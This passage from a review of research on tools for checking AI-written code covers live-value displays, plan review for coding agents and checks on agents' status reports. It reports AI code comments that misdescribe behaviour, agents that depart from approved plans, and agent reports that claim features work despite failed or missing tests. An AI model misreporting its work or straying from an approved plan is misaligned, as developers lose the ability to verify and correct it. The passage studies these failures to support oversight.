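| Median share of time spent reading suggestions, letter pairs | 24.7% | 36.6% |
| Median share of time spent reading suggestions, table | 14.1% | 30.5% |

Ferdowsi and colleagues conclude that live values reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance on the AI. They count the three wrong submissions as over-reliance and the three timeouts as under-reliance, because the participants who timed out never established which suggestions they could use. The evidence is weak. The six failures came from only five people, and in each task a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five (p = 0.206). Participants may also have run out of time only because they worked slowly. Only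 the last difference in the table is statistically significant.

Five of the eight participants with live values noticed the tie by looking at intermediate values. Only one participant without live values found it that way, and four others found it by other means.

Of the three who missed it, one never ran the code. The other two ran a single suggestion on the sample text and didn't notice the tie. One of them had chosen the suggestion partly by "reading the comments on what it was doing". According to its opening comment, the code resolved ties alphabetically, but it didn't. The participant had accepted the AI's description as evidence of what the code did.

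Participants with live values found the table task significantly less demanding and less frustrating. They did not report this for the letter-pair task, perhaps because all of them went on to repair the program, compared with two-thirds of the other group. The display did not make people noticeably more confident. On the letter-pair task, participants without live values tended to be more certain that their program worked on the sample text, although this difference could be due to chance.

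Unlike the coloured borders, live values show only what happens on the current input. They keep no record of which branches have run or which values the programmer has examined. The tie was visible because the researchers had chosen a text that contained one. With a text without a tie, every displayed value could have been right.

### Plans and reports from coding agents

A coding agent may edit many files before its user sees any result, so some interfaces, such as Claude Code and Codex, have a mode in which the agent first writes a plan for the user to approve. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) reports interviews with ten software practitioners about such plans. Six skimmed the plans or limited their time on them, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One said that repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

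Skimming a plan isn't always careless. One practitioner spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Another, though, estimated that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. Some faults can't be found by reading the plan. In one case, an agent proposed a dependency that could not work because of a network restriction, which another team had documented deep in its wiki.

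Waypoint replaces the usual block of text with a structured plan that lists the agent's assumptions, decisions and acceptance criteria, which are conditions the finished program must meet. The developer can challenge an assumption, edit a step or add a criterion. The agent then revises the plan, and the developer can inspect the new version before authorising any code.

Sixteen developers each used both Waypoint and an existing agent's ordinary planning mode. With Waypoint, more of their changes concerned what the software should do and how to verify it, and fewer concerned how the plan was presented. They also felt more in control and more ready to accept the agent's proposed work, but they spent longer on the review.

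These results measure where developers directed their attention and how they felt, not whether they caught more errors. Felder and colleagues also had agents implement all 32 accepted plans and checked whether the code kept the commitments developers had added. This is a useful test of whether agents follow a plan, but code that follows a plan can still be wrong if the plan is wrong.

Greater readiness to accept a plan could even be harmful. Felder and colleagues cite research in which reviewing a plausible plan increased misplaced trust, and interviews in which developers reviewed code less because they assumed that agents had followed their plans. But a study of 16,991 runs by programming agents found that agents often departed from the plans they were given. An acceptance criterion in an approved plan only describes a check, so an interface that displays it should make clear whether anyone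 has run that check.

Some interfaces try to direct attention to code that is likely to be wrong. O'Brien and colleagues note that such cues can work, but cite a study in which one common version did not change programmers' behaviour. That version highlighted the parts of the code to which the language model had assigned the lowest probability. A model can assign a high probability to a wrong line, and its probabilities don't show what anyone tested.

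A display based on records would be closer to the coloured spreadsheet. It could show, next to each claim in an agent's report, FaithDetector's judgement and the evidence for it. Yang and colleagues also cite Hasan and Biswas's recommendation that agents link their status reports to the commands they ran, the changes they made and checks of the system's state. But the test of FaithDetector did not show whether developers who see its judgements catch more errors.

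Such a display would also need more than two colours, because the label "unfaithful" covers both contradicted and unsupported claims. If an agent reports that a payment feature works, the record might contain a failed test that the agent ignored, or no test of the feature. The developer has to fix the feature in the first case and test it in the second.
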